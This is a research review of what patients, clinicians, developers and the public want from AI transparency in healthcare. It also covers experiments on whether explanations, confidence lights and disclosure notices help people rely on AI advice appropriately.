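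The company's staff all insisted that the doctor, not the software's maker, was liable for any diagnosis. Nine of the 18 radiologists in the European interviews were willing to accept full responsibility for AI errors. But LungX's screen gave doctors little indication of how certain the model was. Anyone who expects doctors to take the blame for relying on a result should at least tell them how reliable it is.

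### Is validation enough?

Clinicians may not need explanations at all, since they care so much about whether a tool works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they use many laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry. By the same logic, a hospital should insist on good evidence that an AI tool helps patients and not worry about how it reaches its answers.

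Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation instead. They accept that explanations can help researchers study a model's general behaviour. But a doctor who sees the reasons for one prediction often cannot tell whether they are sound, and has to rely on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for example, she may assume that the model has recognised the kidney when it has reacted to something else in the same part of the image.

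The explanation may also be wrong about the model. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) points out that many AI devices on the American market are black boxes, whose workings people cannot follow. To explain one, a developer has to add a second method that describes it from the outside. LIME, the method behind the bar charts in the British workshops, does this by randomly altering copies of a patient's record and measuring how the predictions change. Because the changes are random, two runs can give different explanations, so the data scientists ran LIME 20 times for each patient. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds such methods unstable, inconsistent and poorly tested in clinics.

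Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can demand thorough testing of every tool and decide separately whether it also needs explanations. A program that speeds up image processing may not need them, but one that predicts complications might.

They also reject the comparison with drugs and consider an X-ray machine a better parallel, because only trained specialists may operate it and their training helps them notice when it goes wrong. The radiologists who compared AI to MRI scanners would presumably agree. But knowing how a scanner works in general is different from getting a reason for every image, so this argument supports training and information about a tool's failures more than feature attributions.

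They answer that the kidney example applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor knows what a high glucose level means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. This is true, but the false alarm in the British workshops came from this kind of data, even though the doctors could understand every reason on the list.

Cinà and colleagues make a stronger argument about developers, who can use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They add that trials often include unrepresentative patients and go out of date. Critics also say that more understandable models are less accurate, but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend such models against this criticism. The loss of accuracy varies from case to case, and there was none in the heart attack example.

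The comparison with drugs is also weak because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, while the performance of an AI tool can change with the patients and with how staff keep records. This is a reason to repeat validation in each hospital, and explanations cannot replace it. However, even the best validation measures only average performance, so it cannot show a physician that a particular alert came from a loose sensor. A list of the inputs behind the alert might help the physician notice this.

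Both sides want doctors to know more about the tools they use. *Trust and accuracy*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports Ghassemi's view that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population its data came from. The pathologists wanted similar information before their first case. Ghassemi doubts that showing a model's reasoning will serve the same purpose, and cites an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula.

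## Surveys and ranking exercises that compare groups

Interviews with patients are hard to compare with interviews with clinicians because the researchers asked about different tools in different ways. In a survey, researchers can ask every group the same questions. Smith and colleagues did this for generative AI and found that users, builders and policymakers want much the same information. The groups differ far more in how much of that information they say they can get.

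### One questionnaire for three groups

The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Its 400 respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders, who develop AI models or put them into products, and 56 policymakers, who work on AI regulation and policy or advise on it. The questionnaire covered 13 kinds of information. Six are things a person might see while using a tool:

- a label saying that AI wrote the text
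- an explanation in everyday language
- a confidence indicator, which states how sure the system is of its answer
- usage limits, meaning what people should and should not use the tool for
- sources
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions behind the tool's answers

The other seven concern the company and the oversight of its system: training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental effects, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy, and a way to complain or ask for a review.

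Respondents rated the importance of each item from 1 to 5. They also said whether the AI tool they had used last, or one they used regularly, provided it. The importance-availability gap for an item is

$$\text{gap}=100\times\frac{\bar r-1}{4}\;-\;100\times\frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes}+\text{no}}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average rating. The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The second is the percentage who said the tool had the item, among those who answered yes or no. End-users' average rating across all 13 items was about 4.28, which converts to 81.9. On average, 46.9% of them said that an item was available, so their gap is 81.9 − 46.9 = 35 points.

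| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability (%) | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Average gap | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Smallest gap for any item | 20 (usage limits) | 7 (privacy) | 4 (sources) |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

The average gaps in the table come from the paper's main text. The builders' gap is slightly smaller than the difference between the two averages above it. A note to one of the paper's charts gives average gaps of 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0 instead. End-users have by far the largest gap in both sets of figures.

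End-users' average importance score is only 1.8 points below the builders', but their average availability score is 18.2 points below, so nearly all of the difference between the groups is in what people say they can get. This supports Suresh and colleagues' expectation that people in different roles would share many goals.

Confidence indicators have one of the largest gaps in every group, but closing it might not help anyone, because the survey measures whether an indicator exists, not whether it is accurate. If a developer printed "96% confident" under every answer, availability would rise to 100% even if a third of the answers were wrong.

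End-users rated documentation as important, but their gap was 38 points. Only 29% of them knew of system cards, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers, and those who did found them less useful than builders did (69 out of 100, against 80). Publishing more of these documents would therefore do little for most users unless someone also rewrote them.

### What people pick when they have to choose

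The groups agreed partly because of how the survey asked about importance. Average ratings ranged from 3.97 to 4.75 out of 5, so every group considered every item important. Respondents can rate one item highly without rating another lower, and if everyone rates everything highly, the groups have little room to disagree.

The groups differed more on the survey's forced-choice questions. Asked to name the two things that mattered most to them when using AI tools, all three groups chose accuracy and privacy most often. However, end-users were more likely than the others to choose accuracy, and builders were more likely than end-users to choose understanding how the tool works. About a third of policymakers chose knowing that AI had produced the output, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders.

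Respondents then read two short scenarios and picked the three additions to a chatbot's answer that they would find most useful. In the first, which everyone saw, the chatbot said where the magnetic north pole is. All three groups favoured sources, an explanation and a confidence indicator, but 72% of end-users picked sources, compared with 48% of builders.

The second scenario depended on the respondent's role. End-users imagined asking a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who picked usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. One member of a follow-up focus group wanted systems in such cases to state clearly which uses were and were not appropriate.

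The headache scenario had higher stakes than the magnetic pole scenario, but its usage limit was also more helpful because it told the user to see a medical professional. The limit in the magnetic pole scenario told people to use the system only for educational study support and not for final academic claims, which has little relevance to someone who wants to know where the pole is. Some of the 32-point rise may therefore reflect better advice rather than a greater wish to know the system's limits. A fairer test would use equally relevant limits in both scenarios.

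End-users' answers about privacy depended heavily on the form of the question. They rated it among the most important items, but only 11% put it in their top three for the headache scenario. Someone in pain may well want a source first and still object strongly to a company keeping a record of the conversation. A product team therefore needs the ratings to avoid neglecting privacy and the scenario results to decide what to show first.

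When builders had to choose a model for a customer service chatbot, the share who picked at least one item about the company or its oversight rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers had to check a chatbot's answer about transparency standards. They still wanted sources, and their choices changed little from those they had made for the magnetic pole. The decision people face seems to affect what information they want at least as much as their job does.

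### Why builders say they can get more

Availability in this survey means what respondents believe their tool provides. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said privacy information was available. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to look for it and how to interpret it. If so, the company needs to move the existing information to where end-users will see it and make it easier to understand, rather than write something new.

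Other differences may be real, because respondents reported on whichever tool they used and the groups may have used different ones. Someone who builds a chatbot on another company's model probably writes the system prompt and can read it, while the customer who uses the chatbot cannot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give members of each group the same product and ask them to find the same 13 items.

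The gap calculation also drops everyone who answered "I don't know". Only 10 to 35 of the 400 respondents gave this answer for items that appear on the screen, but 121 did for independent audits and 112 for training data. Suppose that out of 100 end-users, 20 say their tool has been through an audit, 40 say it hasn't and 40 don't know. The calculation gives an availability of 20 out of 60, or 33%. If the people who don't know are counted as not having the information, availability falls to 20% and the gap grows by 13 points. The published gaps for audits and training data may therefore be too small if information counts as unavailable to people who don't know whether it exists.

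The sizes of the gaps have no natural meaning either, because the calculation subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating. A gap of 35 does not mean that 35% of users lack something they want. Comparisons between groups are safer, because the gaps are calculated the same way for every group.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 110 through professional networks. Almost two-thirds of respondents were under 35, about a third lived in South Africa, and everyone had to speak English. The policymakers were mainly contacts of the researchers or people those contacts knew. There were only 56 policymakers, so replacing a few of them could noticeably change the results.

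The policymakers surveyed also differ from regulators. The group included people who advise on AI policy, and the questions were about what they could see in a tool they used. The FDA, by contrast, can require a company to submit test results that no user sees. The survey did not cover whether the FDA gets enough evidence to decide on a sepsis alarm. It also did not cover affected people such as loan applicants, who may never see the system that assesses them.

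Smith and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign of power, because the people who build AI have the most influence over which transparency tools exist and what form they take. The results are consistent with this, and model cards are a plausible example. But developers' greater technical knowledge alone would produce the same pattern, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. Both explanations lead to similar practical advice, which is to involve end-users in designing the information meant for them.

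### Patients and clinicians at the same table

A project at Geneva University Hospitals mixed the groups instead of comparing them. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* describes six one-hour workshops, each with 20 to 29 people. The panel included 11 health professionals, three medical students, four patients, a carer, a parent, software developers and administrative staff. They worked in mixed groups of about five to ten, so a nurse might have to defend her view to a patient or a programmer.

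In the first workshop, the organisers gave participants no definition of transparency. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they would want to know, and the organisers sorted the 275 comments into themes. For the second, the organisers prepared cards with possible transparency measures from a Swiss standard for online government, the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they publish. Each participant sorted the cards into essential, useful and accessory, with instructions to ignore feasibility.

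In later workshops, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much of each measure they would need before they accepted a tool. They also voted on practical ways to provide it, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (satisfactory). The table shows nine of the measures.

| Measure | Rated essential | Minimum needed (1–10) | Average vote on the solutions (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of a decision | 84% | 8.2 | 1.86 |
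| The factors that decided the output | 68% | 8.6 | 1.75 |
| The model's confidence | 68% | 8.7 | 1.50 |
| The training data | 68% | 7.6 | 1.75 |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% | 8.2 | 1.51 |
| Independent audits | 52% | 7.6 | 1.75 |
| How the model works in general | 24% | 7.1 | 1.83 |
| Effects on society | 12% | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| Environmental impact of use | 4% | 4.1 | No solution proposed |

Human review came first by a wide margin in the first column, although it is not really a piece of information. Someone who asks for it wants a person to look at the case again, whatever the explanation says. In the second column, confidence and the deciding factors scored slightly higher than human review, but participants' answers varied so much that these small differences mean little. All three items are near the top of both columns, and environmental impact is last in both.

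Participants were much keener to know why a tool had reached a particular output than how the model works in general. They were more interested in explanations of single outputs than the clinicians and regulators in the British workshops were. However, the Geneva cards named only the topic, so participants judged the deciding factors essential without having to read a bar chart first.

The minimum ratings came from five scenarios in which AI played a growing part in a patient's care:

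| What the AI does | Average minimum transparency (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Answers the public's questions | 6.54 |
| Summarises documents for a clinician | 7.18 |
| Decides who is seen first | 7.44 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 |
| Recommends treatment | 7.71 |

The averages rise at every step, as expected if people want more transparency when more is at stake. But more than half of the rise comes between the first two scenarios, and the difference between diagnosis and treatment is only 0.03. Individual answers typically varied by two to four points around the average. Ratings for human review peak at 9.0 for deciding who is seen first, which participants also considered the riskiest use, and drop to 8.2 for treatment, so they do not follow the same order. This is reasonably good evidence that people would accept less transparency from a public information tool than from one that affects care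 directly, but it does not support a finer ranking.

The participants gave these ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on feature attributions, simpler models, chain of thought and the limits of each method. They had also rated the same scenarios before the briefing, which barely changed their ratings, as no scenario's average moved by more than 0.25 points.

Participants in Geneva asked for neither more nor less after a 20-minute lesson on the technology. The lesson was short, though, and the study had no comparison group that rated the scenarios twice without it. The result is a reason to doubt that a brief training session can replace human review or better information, but it is weak evidence about what a longer course would do.

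### Which solutions the Geneva panel accepted

In the last workshop, eight small groups voted on 151 practical solutions, after a round table with lawyers had clarified what the law required. They accepted 79 as they stood, flagged 44 for discussion, sent 26 back for rework and rejected two. The accepted solutions included notices about how the hospital handles data, a charter for governing AI, and stronger external audits.

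One of the two rejected proposals would have recorded the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. This is surprising because patients in the prostate cancer study wanted the pathology report to mention AI. People may see a prescription as a different kind of document, or staff may not have wanted the extra work. Patients' and clinicians' votes were counted together, so we can't tell who objected.

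The mixed groups are good for finding solutions that doctors, patients and software developers can all accept, but their main weakness is that they reveal little about where the three disagree. With only four patients on the panel, separate results for each group would not have meant much anyway. The participants were also volunteers, so they were probably more curious about AI than most patients or staff.

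The right to reach a human contact did worse in the scenarios with the highest stakes, because participants doubted that the hospital could provide it. For the card sort, they were told to ignore such doubts. The 84% figure for human review may therefore overstate how many people would insist on it if they knew how many extra staff it required.

Confidence has a similar problem. People agreed that they wanted to know how sure the system was, but they were less happy with the proposed ways of telling them. Confidence had the highest minimum rating in the table, but the solutions for it scored an average of only 1.50, the lowest that the organisers counted as acceptable. Smith and colleagues found the same demand among chatbot users, so it does not seem limited to one hospital.

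### What the general public wants

Estimating what share of the public holds a view requires a large random sample, which neither the Geneva panel nor the paid survey takers provide. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, drawn from a panel that Pasquini (2026) describes as nationally representative and randomly selected. The full sample has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew also reports that 49% of US adults never use an AI chatbot, a group that Smith and colleagues' sample of generative AI users mostly leaves out.

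Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of Americans consider it extremely or very important to be told when their healthcare provider uses AI. The share who want to be told depends on the task: 81% for analysing scans or making a diagnosis, 72% for taking notes at an appointment, 64% for ordering repeat prescriptions and 56% for scheduling. Some of the heart patients in Stroud and colleagues' focus groups did not need to be told about AI used for scheduling, but only a third of the wider public agreed with them.

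Disclosure is valuable when people would otherwise not know that AI was used, which makes it more important for affected persons than for users. A patient who gets a scan result can't tell whether software helped to read it, while someone who has opened a chatbot already knows that it is AI. This may explain why the figures above seem to contradict Smith and colleagues' survey, where few end-users cared most about knowing that AI had produced an output. In the headache scenario, only 7% put an AI label in their top three.

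Many patients don't know whether AI has been used in their care. In Pew's survey, 16% said that a provider had used it, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. If Pew had dropped the unsure answers, as Smith and colleagues did in calculating availability, the share saying yes would have been 30%, almost double. Even among people who knew that a provider had used AI, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used. That figure is less precise than the others because it comes from a much smaller group of roughly 560 people.

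Among Americans, 63% would also like more say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have. This is a stronger demand than in Stein and colleagues' study, where hospital council members were almost neutral about an opt-out, but the questions differ because a person can want more say without wanting to refuse a tool altogether.

The national sample also supports the preference for human review found in Geneva. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 52% would accept AI translation for a patient if a human did a final review, and another 26% would accept it without one. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would let AI decide alone, and 46% wanted no AI involvement. But Pew asked about a human who checks the result before it takes effect, while the Geneva card described the ability to request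 a review of an automated decision. That ability helps only people who know that AI made the decision and have the energy to challenge it.

A British survey asked more directly about explanations. For its report *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the Alan Turing Institute to survey 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel in late 2024. Respondents could select several things that would make them more comfortable with AI. They most often chose laws and regulation (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against a decision (65%) and information on how an AI system had made a decision about them (61%). People evidently want both an explanation and a way to challenge the result, and the small difference between the last two figures does not justify a bank offering only one.

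An appeal matters less to chatbot users than to refused loan applicants, because chatbot users can ignore a bad answer. In Smith and colleagues' headache scenario, only 8% of end-users put a way to report the answer or request a review in their top three.

The British researchers also told people that AI decisions might be more accurate than human ones but not always possible to explain. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. The 62% seems to include the 37% who thought that humans should always make such decisions and be able to explain them, which would leave only about a quarter who wanted an AI system to decide and always provide an explanation. The trade-off in the question does not always exist, since in the British heart attack example the model that was hardest to understand was also the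 worst. Respondents also face no consequences for giving up accuracy in a questionnaire, so only experiments can show what people do when a wrong answer matters.

Concerns varied with the use. When AI assesses whether someone will repay a loan, 54% of respondents worried about a lack of transparency, compared with 41% when it assesses the risk of cancer from a scan. For the scan, more people worried about professionals relying too much on the technology (64%) and about who would be accountable for mistakes (50%) than about transparency. Only 24% had heard of AI being used to assess loan repayment, so few can have based their concerns about it on experience.

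Large samples also show disagreements within the public that a single category of "end-users" hides. British respondents aged 55 and over most often chose the answer that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while those aged 18 to 34 most often chose the answer that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy. Only about 4% of Smith and colleagues' respondents were 55 or older, so readers can probably learn little from their results about the age group that uses hospitals most. In the United States, 86% of people with high incomes were open to AI handling repeat prescriptions, compared with 59% of those with low incomes. In Britain, people with low incomes and people with few digital skills were both more uncomfortable than average with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

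## Experiments on whether explanations and disclosure help

People may ask for information that does not help them. Researchers can test whether it helps by giving an explanation or a notice to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the two groups. In many of these experiments, doctors or members of the public diagnose patients from written cases or images.

### Two kinds of mistake

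Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A person's overall accuracy can hide these mistakes. Suppose a tool is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone is right about 75. If she accepts all the tool's advice, her score rises to 80, but she also makes all 20 of its mistakes. An explanation that merely makes her more willing to agree would also raise her score, as long as the tool is usually right. To find out whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the advice was wrong.

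### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 457 clinicians in 13 American states took part online. Each read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

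The clinicians assessed two of the patients without help, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. About half the clinicians (226 of 457) also saw heatmaps of the X-rays with the predictions.

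Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of help.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced accuracy to about 62%, and adding heatmaps raised it to only about 64%. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

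Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, a sign of age, not pneumonia, which should have warned the clinicians. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and was surprised that they made so little difference.

One problem, she told the University of Michigan, is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A doctor might think a bright patch shows where to look, when it shows which part of the image the model relied on. A doctor who reads the patch correctly still has to conclude that a model relying on bones to diagnose pneumonia cannot be trusted, and then disregard its advice.

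*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that relied heavily on whether a priest had visited the patient. A developer who discovers this can fix the model by removing the input, but a clinician in the middle of a case can only decide whether to ignore the prediction.

The participants were younger than average for their profession, and radiologists might have read the heatmaps better. But real models often have subtler faults than the ones the researchers planted, and those would be harder to see on a heatmap.

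Heatmaps may add little even when the AI's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

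### When an explanation makes checking easier

Earlier experiments outside medicine suggested that explanations can persuade people to accept an AI system's answers without helping them judge those answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for instance by asking them to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

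In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations sometimes work because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

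A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. A doctor who is shown a heatmap still has to read the X-ray to check the model's answer. A feature attribution for a sepsis alert may be somewhere in between, since a nurse can check the heart-rate sensor in a few seconds, but not whether the model weighs heart rate sensibly.

The same reasoning applies to sources, the addition most end-users picked in Smith and colleagues' survey. A link to the exact sentence makes checking easier than a link to a long report, which may reassure a reader who never opens it.

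### Explanations in plain language

Language models can turn a prediction into a fluent paragraph, which is easier to read than a heatmap but not necessarily easier to check. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) tested such paragraphs on 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about 10 of them.

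Everyone saw the system's prediction. Depending on the group, it came with a confidence score alone, a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
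| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. This is what one would expect if the explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. The written explanations come out best overall because the system was right five times as often as it was wrong:

$$\frac{10\times 13.4-2\times 21.1}{12}\approx 7.7$$

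If the system had been right about only six of the 12 images and people had reacted in the same way, the written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and the confidence score alone by 3.0. By this calculation, a written explanation leads to higher accuracy than the score alone only if the system is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant. When the system was wrong, however, written explanations did more harm than the score alone, and that difference was statistically significant.

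The misleading explanations usually had some factual basis. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign but does not prove cancer, and a person who knows only what the explanation says cannot judge how much it matters. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that less experienced users may treat the explanation as evidence, while experts can compare it with what they already know.

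Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who did the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' expertise. But without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task and were more likely to defer to the AI.

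Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians did best with a prediction alone. Their accuracy rose most in that group and least with written explanations, but the difference of about eight points could be due to chance. Written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, which can help them recognize when they are likely to be wrong and order a test or ask a colleague.

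Radiologists seem to have gained more from a model's written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, some without AI and the others with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
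|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the single diagnosis.

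The group that saw the reasoning also had better advice, because GPT-4 was right in about one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step. Radiologists followed about 90% of correct diagnoses, so the extra correct diagnoses could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points between this group and the group shown a single diagnosis. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. But this comparison left out cases where the advice mattered more, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. A hospital could reasonably ask for step-by-step answers because they are more accurate, but the evidence that reading the steps helps is weaker.

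### Training and warning lights

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether doctors trained in AI still over-rely on it. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. They had 75 minutes to work through six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

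Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group received flawed recommendations for only half its cases, so if those physicians did equally well on the other half, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Physicians didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

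In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect the physicians. Because every participant had received the training, the trial does not rule out that it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. A 20-minute briefing, like the one that barely changed what the Geneva panel asked for, would probably achieve less.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Again, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard set of test questions. They also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6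 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The lights showed physicians where to look more closely but did not explain the diagnosis. In interviews, many clinicians ask for something close to this kind of guidance. The lights also reduced the work of checking, because a physician could spend most of her time on the recommendations marked red.

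The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors, and other language models may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models share a blind spot, the light will be green for a wrong answer and may make over-reliance worse. Before buying such a system, a hospital should find out how often the light is green for the model's natural errors.

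### Clinicians who reject correct advice

Under-reliance on AI may be more common than over-reliance in some settings, though it gets less attention. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies of more than 300 medical professionals, who read images or recordings such as knee scans, spinal X-rays and heart traces. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

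When the AI disagreed with them, the participants kept their original answer 72% of the time. They seldom gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they kept their mistake were roughly twice the odds that they corrected it. AI advice still improved average accuracy, by 2 points according to the paper's abstract and 3.5 according to its main analysis.

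Cabitza and colleagues report that only 28% of decisions showed appropriate reliance. This figure overstates the problem because, when the participant and the AI are both right from the start, they count the case as appropriate only if the participant becomes more confident. If a radiologist and the AI are both right from the start on 65 of 100 scans, and her confidence rises on 15 of them, the other 50 don't count as appropriate reliance, although she made no mistake on them and may already have been certain. The separate figures for kept and corrected mistakes are therefore more informative. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, also see under-reliance as the bigger problem.

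Other experiments have found severe over-reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

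The early run of correct suggestions may partly explain the difference, because it gave the radiologists good reason to trust the product. The order of decisions may also matter. All the participants in the six studies answered before they saw the AI's answer, and people often stick to what they have already said. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders and found that people who saw the AI's answer first tended to defer to it more. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order.

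Making doctors decide first therefore protects them from some of the AI's mistakes but may also make them hold on to their own. When a tool is right four times out of five, doctors have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A hospital should measure how often its own staff make each mistake before deciding which one to try to prevent.

Physicians can over-rely on advice from humans as well as from AI. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians received right or wrong advice about chest X-rays. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human radiologist. Wrong advice misled physicians in both cases.

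### Telling patients that AI wrote a message

Some clinicians fear that disclosure will put patients off. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with surveys at Duke's health system in late 2023. The surveys went to 2,511 members of a volunteer advisory committee, nearly all of them current or former patients, and 1,455 responded.

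The participants read replies to three imaginary messages, one a week, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. A doctor wrote some of the replies. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors checked and changed minimally. Each reply had either a notice attributing it to AI or to a human, or no notice. The researchers assigned the notices at random, so some were false. This let them separate people's opinion of the text from their reaction to the notice.

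Participants were more satisfied with AI replies than with human ones, by 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and felt more cared for, by 0.43 points. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But a notice that AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a notice that a human had written it, and by 0.09 points compared with no notice.

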